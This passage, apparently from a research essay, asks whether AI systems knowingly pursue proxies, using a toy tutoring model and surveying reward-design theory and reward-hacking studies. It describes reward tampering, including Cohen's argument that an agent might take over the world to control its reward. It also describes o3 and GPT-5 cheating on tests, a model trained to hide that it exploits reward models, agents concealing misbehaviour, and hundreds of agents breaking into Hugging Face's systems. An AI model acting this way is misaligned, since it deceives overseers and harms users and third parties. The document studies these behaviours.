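The score-only planner is the same as the score-only tutor, with a variable for marks and none for learning. The certain planner has a variable for each and chooses lessons to increase learning, but it is a version of the mistaken tutor because it gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that a lesson adds as much learning as it adds marks. Its plans are the same whether it takes marks and learning to be one quantity, as in a strict identity belief, or two that always agree. The uncertain planner also chooses lessons to increase learning, but it gives the certain planner's hypothesis only a probability of p. It gives the remaining 1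 − p to the hypothesis that drilling inflates the score, so that a drill adds 14 marks but only 2 units of learning.

### Two pupils who can't explain

The learning that the uncertain planner expects from a drill is

14p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 12p.

Teaching adds 10 units on either hypothesis, so the planner drills as long as p is more than two thirds.

Suppose p, the probability that marks equal learning, starts at 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. After drilling a topic, the planner asks the pupil to explain a step in her own words, and she can't. If this happens 90% of the time when drilling inflates the score and 10% of the time when it doesn't, then by Bayes' theorem each failure divides the odds by nine. They fall to about 2.1 to 1 after one failure and 0.23 to 1 after two.

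| Failures so far | p | Expected learning from drilling | Expected learning from teaching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 13.4 | 10 | Drill |
| 1 | 0.68 | 10.1 | 10 | Drill |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 10 | Teach |

The planner can also give up the better lesson through bad luck, because even if marks do equal learning, two pupils in a row will fail to explain a step 1% of the time.

A planner that looks ahead can work out whether the questions are worth asking. At p = 0.95, a single question is worth nothing, because the planner will drill whatever the answer is. Two questions have a 5% chance of producing two failures (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01), in which case teaching would produce about 5.7 more units of learning than drilling. Asking both is therefore worth about 0.29 units for each later lesson.

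### Why the other two never change

The certain planner can ask pupils the same questions, but no answer will change its plan. Bayes' theorem cannot lower a probability of 1, so the planner treats every failure as one of the 10% it expects anyway. A planner that was only very confident that marks equal learning, at odds of a billion to one, would switch to teaching after ten failures in a row.

The score-only planner keeps drilling for a different reason: it has no hypothesis about learning that the failures could count against. It can revise its forecasts of marks, and would stop drilling if the examiners started setting new questions every year. But a discovery about learning can affect its choices only by changing those forecasts.

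Both planners always drill, so a developer could tell them apart by checking whether facts about learning change their predictions of the score. Suppose she tells both planners that a new kind of lesson adds 12 units of learning and says nothing about marks. The certain planner will forecast 12 marks. The score-only planner has no variable that this report could change, so its forecast stays the same.

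The test works only if the planner hasn't already seen similar reports alongside marks. Otherwise, the score-only planner might have learned that pupils who explain well also score well, and it could use explanations to forecast marks without representing learning. The developer could also run the test in reverse, by having a typing error add marks to a pupil's record. The score-only planner makes no estimate of learning, but if the certain planner uses one to decide when a pupil can move on, the extra marks will lead it to move her on sooner.

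### Treating the stated reward as evidence

The uncertain planner has a large advantage over most programs because its designers gave it a variable for learning and made learning its aim. Designers usually supply only a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat this function as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

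In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the first lava it meets. But Alice tested her reward only in places without lava, where a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour. A robot that knows this can infer that her reward is not evidence of whether she wants it to avoid lava.

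The formal version assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training. If the true reward is r\*, the probability that a designer writes down the proxy r̂ is proportional to

exp(λ·U),

where U is the true reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following r̂, and λ measures how good the designer is at choosing. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from the proxy to a probability for each possible true reward. In one approximation, it works out how it would behave in training under the proxy and treats that behaviour as a set of expert demonstrations.

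Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava in the tests. Robots using their method crossed lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot sometimes headed for the lava, while the robot using the method went to targets that both sensors detected. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped, but it did much worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

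The robots in the experiments avoided lava partly because they planned cautiously, for the worst case among a sample of possible rewards. An appendix to the paper points out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average of the possible rewards, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the plan. Likewise, the uncertain planner at p = 0.95 chooses exactly as it would if it were sure that a drill adds 13.4 units. Its uncertainty makes a difference only when new evidence arrives.

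Worst-case planning requires a baseline, or zero point, for each possible reward, and the choice of baseline can change the plan. Suppose a tutor doesn't know whether its designers want marks or learning. Measured from zero, teaching scores 10 under either goal, while drilling scores 14 for marks and 2 for learning, so a tutor that plans for the worst case teaches. Measured from what drilling achieves, drilling scores 0 under either goal, while teaching scores −4 for marks and 8 for learning, so the same tutor drills. Of the baselines Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

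### When the designer can't measure what she wants

Inverse reward design suits a designer who failed to foresee something, but the tutoring program's developers reward marks for a different reason, so it suits them less well.

Suppose first that every topic in training has new exam questions each year, so that rewarding marks and rewarding learning both lead to teaching. A designer who wants learning is then as likely to write "marks" as a designer who wants marks, so the reward is not evidence for either aim over the other. When the planner is later given a topic with predictable questions, it will rightly still be uncertain whether its designers would want it to drill. The score-only planner is incapable of this uncertainty.

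Now suppose that training includes a predictable topic, where rewarding marks leads to drilling, and that the designer could choose only between rewarding marks and rewarding learning. If λ is 0.25, the formula implies that a designer who wants learning would reward marks only 12% of the time, because doing so gets her 2 units instead of the 10 she would get by rewarding learning. A designer who wants marks would reward them 73% of the time. A planner that starts with even odds between the two goals will therefore be 86% confident that its designers want marks.

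The conclusion is wrong because the developers can't observe learning, so they may not have noticed that drilling produces so little of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the designer chooses a proxy that leads to behaviour close to optimal for a true reward she knows implicitly. But a designer can know implicitly that she wants pupils to understand and still be unable to tell which of two programs achieves that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple, and they planned to study systematic errors.

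The method also requires the robot to represent the stated reward, a range of possible true rewards, the training environment, and how designers choose rewards. Its initial probabilities must give some weight to the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if their robot described terrain only by colour values, probably none of the rewards it could consider would match what Alice wants. Similarly, a tutor that can't represent learning can't infer that its developers want students to learn. Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

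### Near and distant models of reward

Uncertainty can also lead a planner towards the proxy. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They found that the agent can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

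Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly indicates how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent's reward equals the number on the box under the distant model, and the number in the camera's image under the near model. Both models fit the agent's past rewards perfectly as long as nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

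To get from here to a bad outcome, Cohen needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and tests its hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out regarding the near model as vastly less plausible than the distant one.
4. A test is cheap.
5. The agent's options are rich enough that it could probably take control of its reward permanently, which may mean taking over the world.
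6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent might hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, refuting the distant model. The agent would get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and making sure nobody can interfere. The last two assumptions imply that it would succeed.

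This agent and the uncertain planner draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose the agent is a tutor that is unsure whether its reward depends on learning or on marks. It drills a topic, finds that the pupil can't explain anything, and receives a reward of 14. A reward based on learning would have been about 2, so the tutor concludes that its reward depends on marks and keeps drilling. Given the same high mark and the same pupil, the uncertain planner becomes more inclined to teach. Both update their beliefs sensibly, but the uncertain planner already aims at learning and is finding out how well marks measure it, while Cohen's agent is finding out what produces the reward it aims at.

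Neither has confused the proxy with the goal. Cohen's agent represents the number on the box and the number in the camera as different things, and it runs an experiment to separate them. It may even understand that its designers care about the box.

### How far the argument reaches

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates games, and the agent can hardly test the difference through chess moves. But an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work can represent the near model with little added complexity. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents with detailed models of the world.

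One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times in training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the near model could account for this by adding an exception for whenever someone presses the "invalid" button. Each exception makes the near model slightly more complex, so enough of them might make the agent ignore that model. He considers this worth investigating.

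The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would lose too much of that reward by experimenting. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as one remedy, along with imitating people, avoiding risk, and inferring people's aims from their behaviour, but they have concerns about each.

The interviewers also raised Turner's objection that reward need not become the agent's aim. Cohen replied that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to discover what each game rewards, so it must treat the score as evidence about what to aim for. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

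The first reply is convincing for agents that must learn new aims while they act. It is less convincing for agents like the one trained on CoinRun, which had learned to run right and didn't need any hypothesis about reward. Cohen says that an agent which "just wants to win at chess" is the same as one that firmly believes reward comes from winning. The two may behave identically, but only the second needs to represent reward, so only the second could mistake reward for something else.

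### Scoring observations and scoring the world

Cohen's agent receives its reward as an input, which is also how researchers usually describe ideal reinforcement learners. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that receives an observation and a reward at every step. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives each a probability, and chooses actions with high expected reward.

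Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents of this kind would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent gives probability q to the box's existence, and it expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth at least q, because if the box exists the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most q·r̄ + (1 − q). The agent will therefore start using the box no later than when

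q > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.6, for example, a probability of about 0.71 is enough.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a specific goal would use the box too, because they define its success by what it observes. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to give itself predictable ones. But an agent that seeks knowledge would not rely on the box, since it learns little from inputs it wrote itself. Judging success by observations therefore doesn't always lead an agent to deceive itself.

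"Delusion" is also slightly misleading here, because the reward-seeking agent changes only its reward. It still receives all its other information about the world, so it needn't believe anything false. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. In a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only losing its program can lower its reward.

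A planner can instead apply its utility function to the world as it models it. A planner that scores observations chooses the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a)·u(o), summed over the observations o that might follow, while one that scores the modelled world maximises Σ P(s | a)·u(s), summed over possible states of the world s. Suppose a tutor can edit the gradebook to show 100 marks without the pupil learning anything more.

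| What the planner scores | What it represents | Marks it predicts from editing | Learning it predicts from editing | Does it edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | Marks only | 100 | No prediction | Yes |
| Marks | Marks and learning, correctly | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Learning | Marks and learning, as always equal | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Learning | Marks and learning, correctly | 100 | 0 | No |

Scoring the modelled world thus protects the goal only if the model represents the goal separately from the proxy and gets the relation between them right. The certain planner scores learning, but if it were certain that even marks it had typed in itself reflected learning, it would edit the gradebook to help its pupils learn. If a system learns its own model, somebody would also have to work out which part of the model represents learning before the utility function could refer to it.

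### Objectives that leave something out

A planner that never tampers with its score can still do harm if its objective omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value.

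One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 18. The system might first move all four to 5, which raises the true utility to 20, the highest possible. But it can increase its own objective further by taking resources from diversity and well-being. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. Its objective has then risen from 6 to about 14.1, and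 the true utility has fallen from 20 to the same value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that whenever such a process converges, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If well-being were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise revenue. That would increase the system's objective, so the objective can't yet have reached its maximum.

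This doesn't yet show that the result is bad, since the omitted attributes might matter very little. The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited harm. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee.

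The robot in this model is a black box whose objective depends only on the included attributes. The theorems hold whether the system has no representation of community well-being or predicts it perfectly but gives it no weight, so they can't show whether a harmful system has mistaken the proxy for the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in its objective would then be a real gain, but the robot would need some way to track things that nobody had mentioned to it. The second is for people to replace the proxy from time to time. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. But if the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change the world too fast, people can keep improving things by always including in the proxy the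 attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This requires people to know which attributes those are.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. He gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y, and a true utility of x + y. Neither feature can be negative, and resource limits require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a utility of about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and we maximise happiness alone, we end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

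The example meets the compactness condition, but whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Starting from 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but starting from 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25 because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, so it is too weak to explain why proxies fail in practice. Neth argues that it is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Proxies can surely fail even if there is such a limit.

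He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, so under this condition it can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than when we started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start, while Actual Balance holds if we start with 3 of each but not with 2.

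Neth also calculates that maximising happiness alone yields about 2.4 units less utility than the best state, and 1.75 less than staying with happiness and beauty both at 3. Measuring beauty and pursuing the true utility would therefore be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than about 2.4 units.

His results also cover proxies that merely correlate with the goal, as marks do with learning. But they assume a system can always trade a little of one thing for a little of another. The tutoring program has only two lessons, and drilling still adds 2 units of learning, so learning doesn't fall to zero. If the program could replace explanation with exam practice minute by minute, and every replacement raised marks, the first theorem would apply and explanation would eventually disappear.

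Neth says that his argument concerns the long run, and he doesn't estimate how soon a proxy fails. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about how often proxies fail in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated many small environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards, and increased how strongly the program optimised the proxy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward fell at some point as optimisation of the proxy increased. The environments were artificial and the rewards randomly chosen, so the figure isn't an estimate for real systems, but it does show that failure is common but not inevitable.

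Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. Each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, and the point's coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction, and training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training increases both at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may reduce the true reward. They explain this without referring to what the program represents.

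They recommend stopping early, before the true reward can fall. Neth discusses a similar strategy, in which people stop optimising when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. People need to notice whether they are getting closer to the goal or further from it, but they don't have to measure this precisely. He points out that noticing the change can be difficult when harm is delayed or has other causes, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

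Under this strategy, the planner doesn't need to represent the goal, because the people watching it do. If the tutoring program's developers noticed that drilled pupils couldn't explain what they had learned, they could stop even the score-only planner. The uncertain planner can correct itself without them, as long as it keeps asking pupils to explain.

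## Language models that pursue a proxy and can say it is not the goal

We know that the knowing tutor represents the difference between marks and learning because we defined the example that way. We can't stipulate what a large language model represents, but we can ask it about its behaviour, and some models have answered that what they had just done was not what the user wanted. If these answers are good evidence of what the models represented when they acted, the models knowingly pursued a proxy, and conflating the proxy with the goal can't explain what they did.

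### What o3 said about its own plan

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring or breaking the rules of a task, instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes examples from tests of programming and research skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that its tests don't give the models rewards, so the models probably learned this behaviour in training. Here the proxy is the test score, and the goal is the software the user asked for.

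Most of the examples come from o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out instead of calculating it, and also interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On other tasks, however, o3 reliably said its hacks fit the user's intentions.

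METR contrasts o3 with older programs, such as one that played a boat-racing game without knowing what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. Like the habit tutor or the score-only tutor, that program could not have known it was exploiting anything. But o3 can describe which behaviours users object to and why. METR concludes that o3 understands what users want and has aims that conflict with theirs.

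On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added a sentence to the prompt telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned a hack in most runs. It also planned one in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell that this scenario was contrived. METR knows of only one case in which a person hacked its tasks in a similar way, even though it paid people for high scores.

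A manager who has merely stopped thinking about her customers should change her plan when someone reminds her of them. The reminders to o3 failed, which is evidence against this kind of neglect, but it doesn't establish that o3 knowingly pursued the proxy, because a habit would resist reminders too. Training may have reinforced certain ways of getting high scores, which o3 then used without considering what the user wanted. Its answers to METR's question could have come from a separate ability to judge plans.

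### Tests that contradict the instructions

A correct program normally passes its tests, so a model's success rarely shows whether it was pursuing the tests or the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing sets of programming problems so that no program could both follow the written description and pass. In the "one-off" version, they altered one expected answer, so that a program might have to classify 7 as not prime to pass. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added another that required a different answer for the same input. They told the models to follow the description and not to edit the tests, and counted every pass as cheating.

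GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones in the set from large software projects. In the other set, where each problem needs only a short program, it passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. The wording of the instructions also strongly affected how often the models cheated. On short conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.

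A model has to distinguish the description from the tests to follow an instruction to prioritise the description, so GPT-5 was at least capable of telling them apart. It may not have done so under the looser instructions, which didn't mention that the tests might be wrong. The loosest version asked for a program that passed all the tests, so a model could reasonably have thought that the user wanted the tests to pass.

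Zhong and colleagues also let the models stop work and report a faulty task to a person. On the conflicting tasks from large projects, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models may often have noticed the fault and cheated because they had no approved way to act on it.

A model can cheat here without giving up the goal for the score. If it edits a faulty test to match the description, it breaks an explicit rule but may still deliver the program the user described. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cheated mostly by editing tests. In *Breaking Bad*, a later study that used some of the same tasks, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that another Qwen model justified such edits by saying, for example, that the test contained a typo.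 If this was its real reason, it represented the test as a measure that could be wrong, which is more than conflation or knowing pursuit requires. A program that gives a wrong answer only for the input in the test is a clearer case of pursuing the score, and GPT-5 and o3 wrote such programs more often.

### From the answer to the act

When o3 says that its plan is not what the user wants, it shows that it can represent the difference between the two, but not necessarily that it did so when it made the plan. METR asked afterwards, and o3 could have worked out the answer then by reading its own plan as it would read anyone else's.

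Repeating the question doesn't show whether o3 knew the answer all along or worked it out only when asked. If a model would answer "no" 95% of the time in either case, ten "no" answers in a row have a probability of about 60% in both, so they don't favour either hypothesis. Showing the plan to a model that hadn't written it would be more useful. If that model answered "no" just as reliably, o3's answers would show only that the plan is easy to judge.

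A model can also have the relevant knowledge without using it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested whether models represent three concepts: taking an illegitimate shortcut, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an automated evaluator will check one's work. For each concept, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The two sentences in each pair differed, as far as possible, only in that concept. The researchers used 60 pairs to find a corresponding direction in the network's activity, and this direction sorted all 20 remaining pairs correctly. This is good evidence that the models can tell an illegitimate shortcut from an ordinary solution when they read about one. But a model might recognise a shortcut in a story and not use that distinction when it writes code, much as the image classifiers gave too little weight to what they had encoded about birds.

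### Reasoning written before the act

What a model writes before it acts is better evidence than its answer to a later question. In one example from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed 23 times at a hard programming problem. It then wrote that it could not produce a solution and "might cheat", and considered using a forbidden function that would return the answer.

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation that produces a model's behaviour, but it is more reliable when the model needs it. A METR progress report (2025) described experiments in which models could use clues to answer questions. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use. A complicated hack probably requires written reasoning too, so the plan in a transcript is likely the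 one the model followed.

The model could carry out the plan without remarking that it is cheating, so METR's finding gives more reason to take the plan at face value than the remark. Experimenters could test the remark's effect by deleting it, letting the model continue from that point, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

A model's failure to say that the proxy is not the goal isn't good evidence that it conflates the two. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite research by Anthropic's interpretability team, which found that an internal state resembling desperation makes hacking more likely, and that what the model writes can show no sign of emotion. A model could similarly represent that its plan is illegitimate without writing that down.

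Without a model's written reasoning, it is hard to tell even whether the model has hacked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tested automated judges that read records of agents at work. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judges caught about 62% of hacks when they could read the agents' reasoning, and 44% when they could see only the actions and their results. The agents had instructions to hack, and another model had edited their reasoning to remove open references to hacking, so the exact figures may not apply to spontaneous hacking.

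### A model trained to please reward models

Training can change what a model says about its behaviour without changing the behaviour much. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models (the learned rewards that developers use to train chatbots) and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

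They first trained Llama on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited 47 of these biases. The model also became more likely to exploit the other five. This suggests that it used what it had learned from the documents about reward models, and had not just acquired a separate habit for each bias. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this would be modelling.

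When a user asked about its odd habits, the model replied that reward models favour them and that these biases "do not reflect actual human preferences". This reply directly distinguishes the proxy, what reward models favour, from the goal, what people prefer. However, the documents the model had learned from described the reward models' preferences as biases, so it may only have been repeating those documents.

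Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model not to reveal its objective. It kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate but almost never confessed. In reply to the same user, it now said that it simply found giving probabilities as odds helpful. It is more likely that training changed what the model says than that the model began to confuse the proxy with what people want. If so, a model's claim that its behaviour serves the user is weak evidence that it confuses the two.

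The original model was more likely to reveal the biases when it wrote outside its usual role as the assistant. When Anthropic's researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it wrote about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. In the replication, both methods worked before the concealment training but not after it.

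Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many features that each respond to a limited range of inputs. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests that the model had connected its habits with what it had learned about reward models. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and its activity alone doesn't show that the model uses it. It also seems to concern what reward models favour, so it doesn't show whether the model separately represented what people prefer.

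### Agents that studied their scorer

Later models still cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR tried to estimate the task length at which the model fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR doesn't consider either figure robust. OpenAI acknowledges some cheating in the model's system card, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

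METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment doesn't prove that a model knows it is doing something its user doesn't want, because a planner that pursued only the score would also hide anything it expected the scorer to penalise. Such a planner would have to predict the scorer's reactions, but it wouldn't have to represent the goal.

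A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended.

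The agents seemed to METR to be attacking mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason, and adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

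The agents wrongly thought the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any pass obtained in an unintended way, so they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed with a cheat they had found within hours. So a system can distinguish the proxy from the goal and still have false beliefs about the proxy.

We would expect this much effort to satisfy the scorer from a score-only planner with a detailed but mistaken model of how it will be scored. The agents' comments about permission are harder to explain this way. They often said that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

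A few agents also acted on the distinction. One refused to join the attack, and another avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's systems, though it kept using access it should not have had. Most of the agents were copies of a single internal model, so the others could probably draw the same distinction, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. This is the best evidence so far that models can knowingly pursue a proxy. However, the search for remarks about permission covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and the investigators relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself involved in the incident.

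It is less clear what the agents were pursuing. Some gave up their own chance of a pass to gather information about the scorer for the others, so they were not simply maximising their own scores. This fits the view that training on a reward need not make reward a system's aim, but it doesn't imply that the agents misunderstood what their users wanted.

### Changing what happens inside

Experiments on a model's internal states can test explanations that its statements neither confirm nor rule out. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had three models write short stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, with no examples of hacking. For each model, they used the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story to define a direction they call task badness. When they told a model that its program had failed the tests once, twice and so on, activity along this direction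 rose until about the tenth failure.

They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness typically rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and fell afterwards. But no particular level led to cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

To test whether this state affects cheating, they added or subtracted the direction while Qwen was working. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a small amount reduced this to 83%. The table gives the results for larger amounts, measured as a fraction of the overall size of the network's activity. The last column shows how often its replies to a failed submission pointed out the contradictory tests, in runs where Qwen did not cheat.

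| Amount subtracted | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Up to 0.25, Qwen always recognised that it could not satisfy the tests, but its cheating rate fell from 97% to 39%, and it kept trying honest solutions for longer. A failure to notice the problem therefore can't explain why it cheated more often without the intervention.

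This result doesn't quite establish that Qwen knowingly pursued a proxy. Qwen could recognise that two tests contradict each other from the tests alone, without comparing them with what the user wanted. A planner that represents only the score could do the same. Qwen had instructions not to edit the tests, so it had the information that its cheating was unwanted, but the experiment changed how badly the task seemed to be going, not how Qwen represented the user's wishes.

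When the researchers subtracted 0.5, Qwen stopped cheating for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even just after a message that they had failed. Qwen had a false belief about the score, or something like one, but had not confused the score with the goal. Judging such interventions by cheating rates alone can therefore mislead, since a model that thinks it has already passed has no reason to cheat.

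The pattern differed in the other models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise before it cheated on the impossible tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failed runs whether or not the model cheated, so it did not distinguish cheating from honest failure.

Researchers can also use an internal direction during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes training a model on a number puzzle in which the reward favoured a hack called peeking. Subtracting a penalty from the reward based on activity along a chosen direction reduced peeking to 0.4% or less. Removing the prohibited attempts from training did not reliably prevent hacking. The direction must have carried information about the hack that training could use. But the penalty changes the network it is applied to, so the result provides little evidence about what an unpenalised model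 represents when it peeks.

### When does a model believe something?

An internal state can carry information about a difference without being a belief that the difference exists. In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for treating a state in a language model as something like a belief. The state should be accurate on matters where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents a claim as true also represents its negation as false. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

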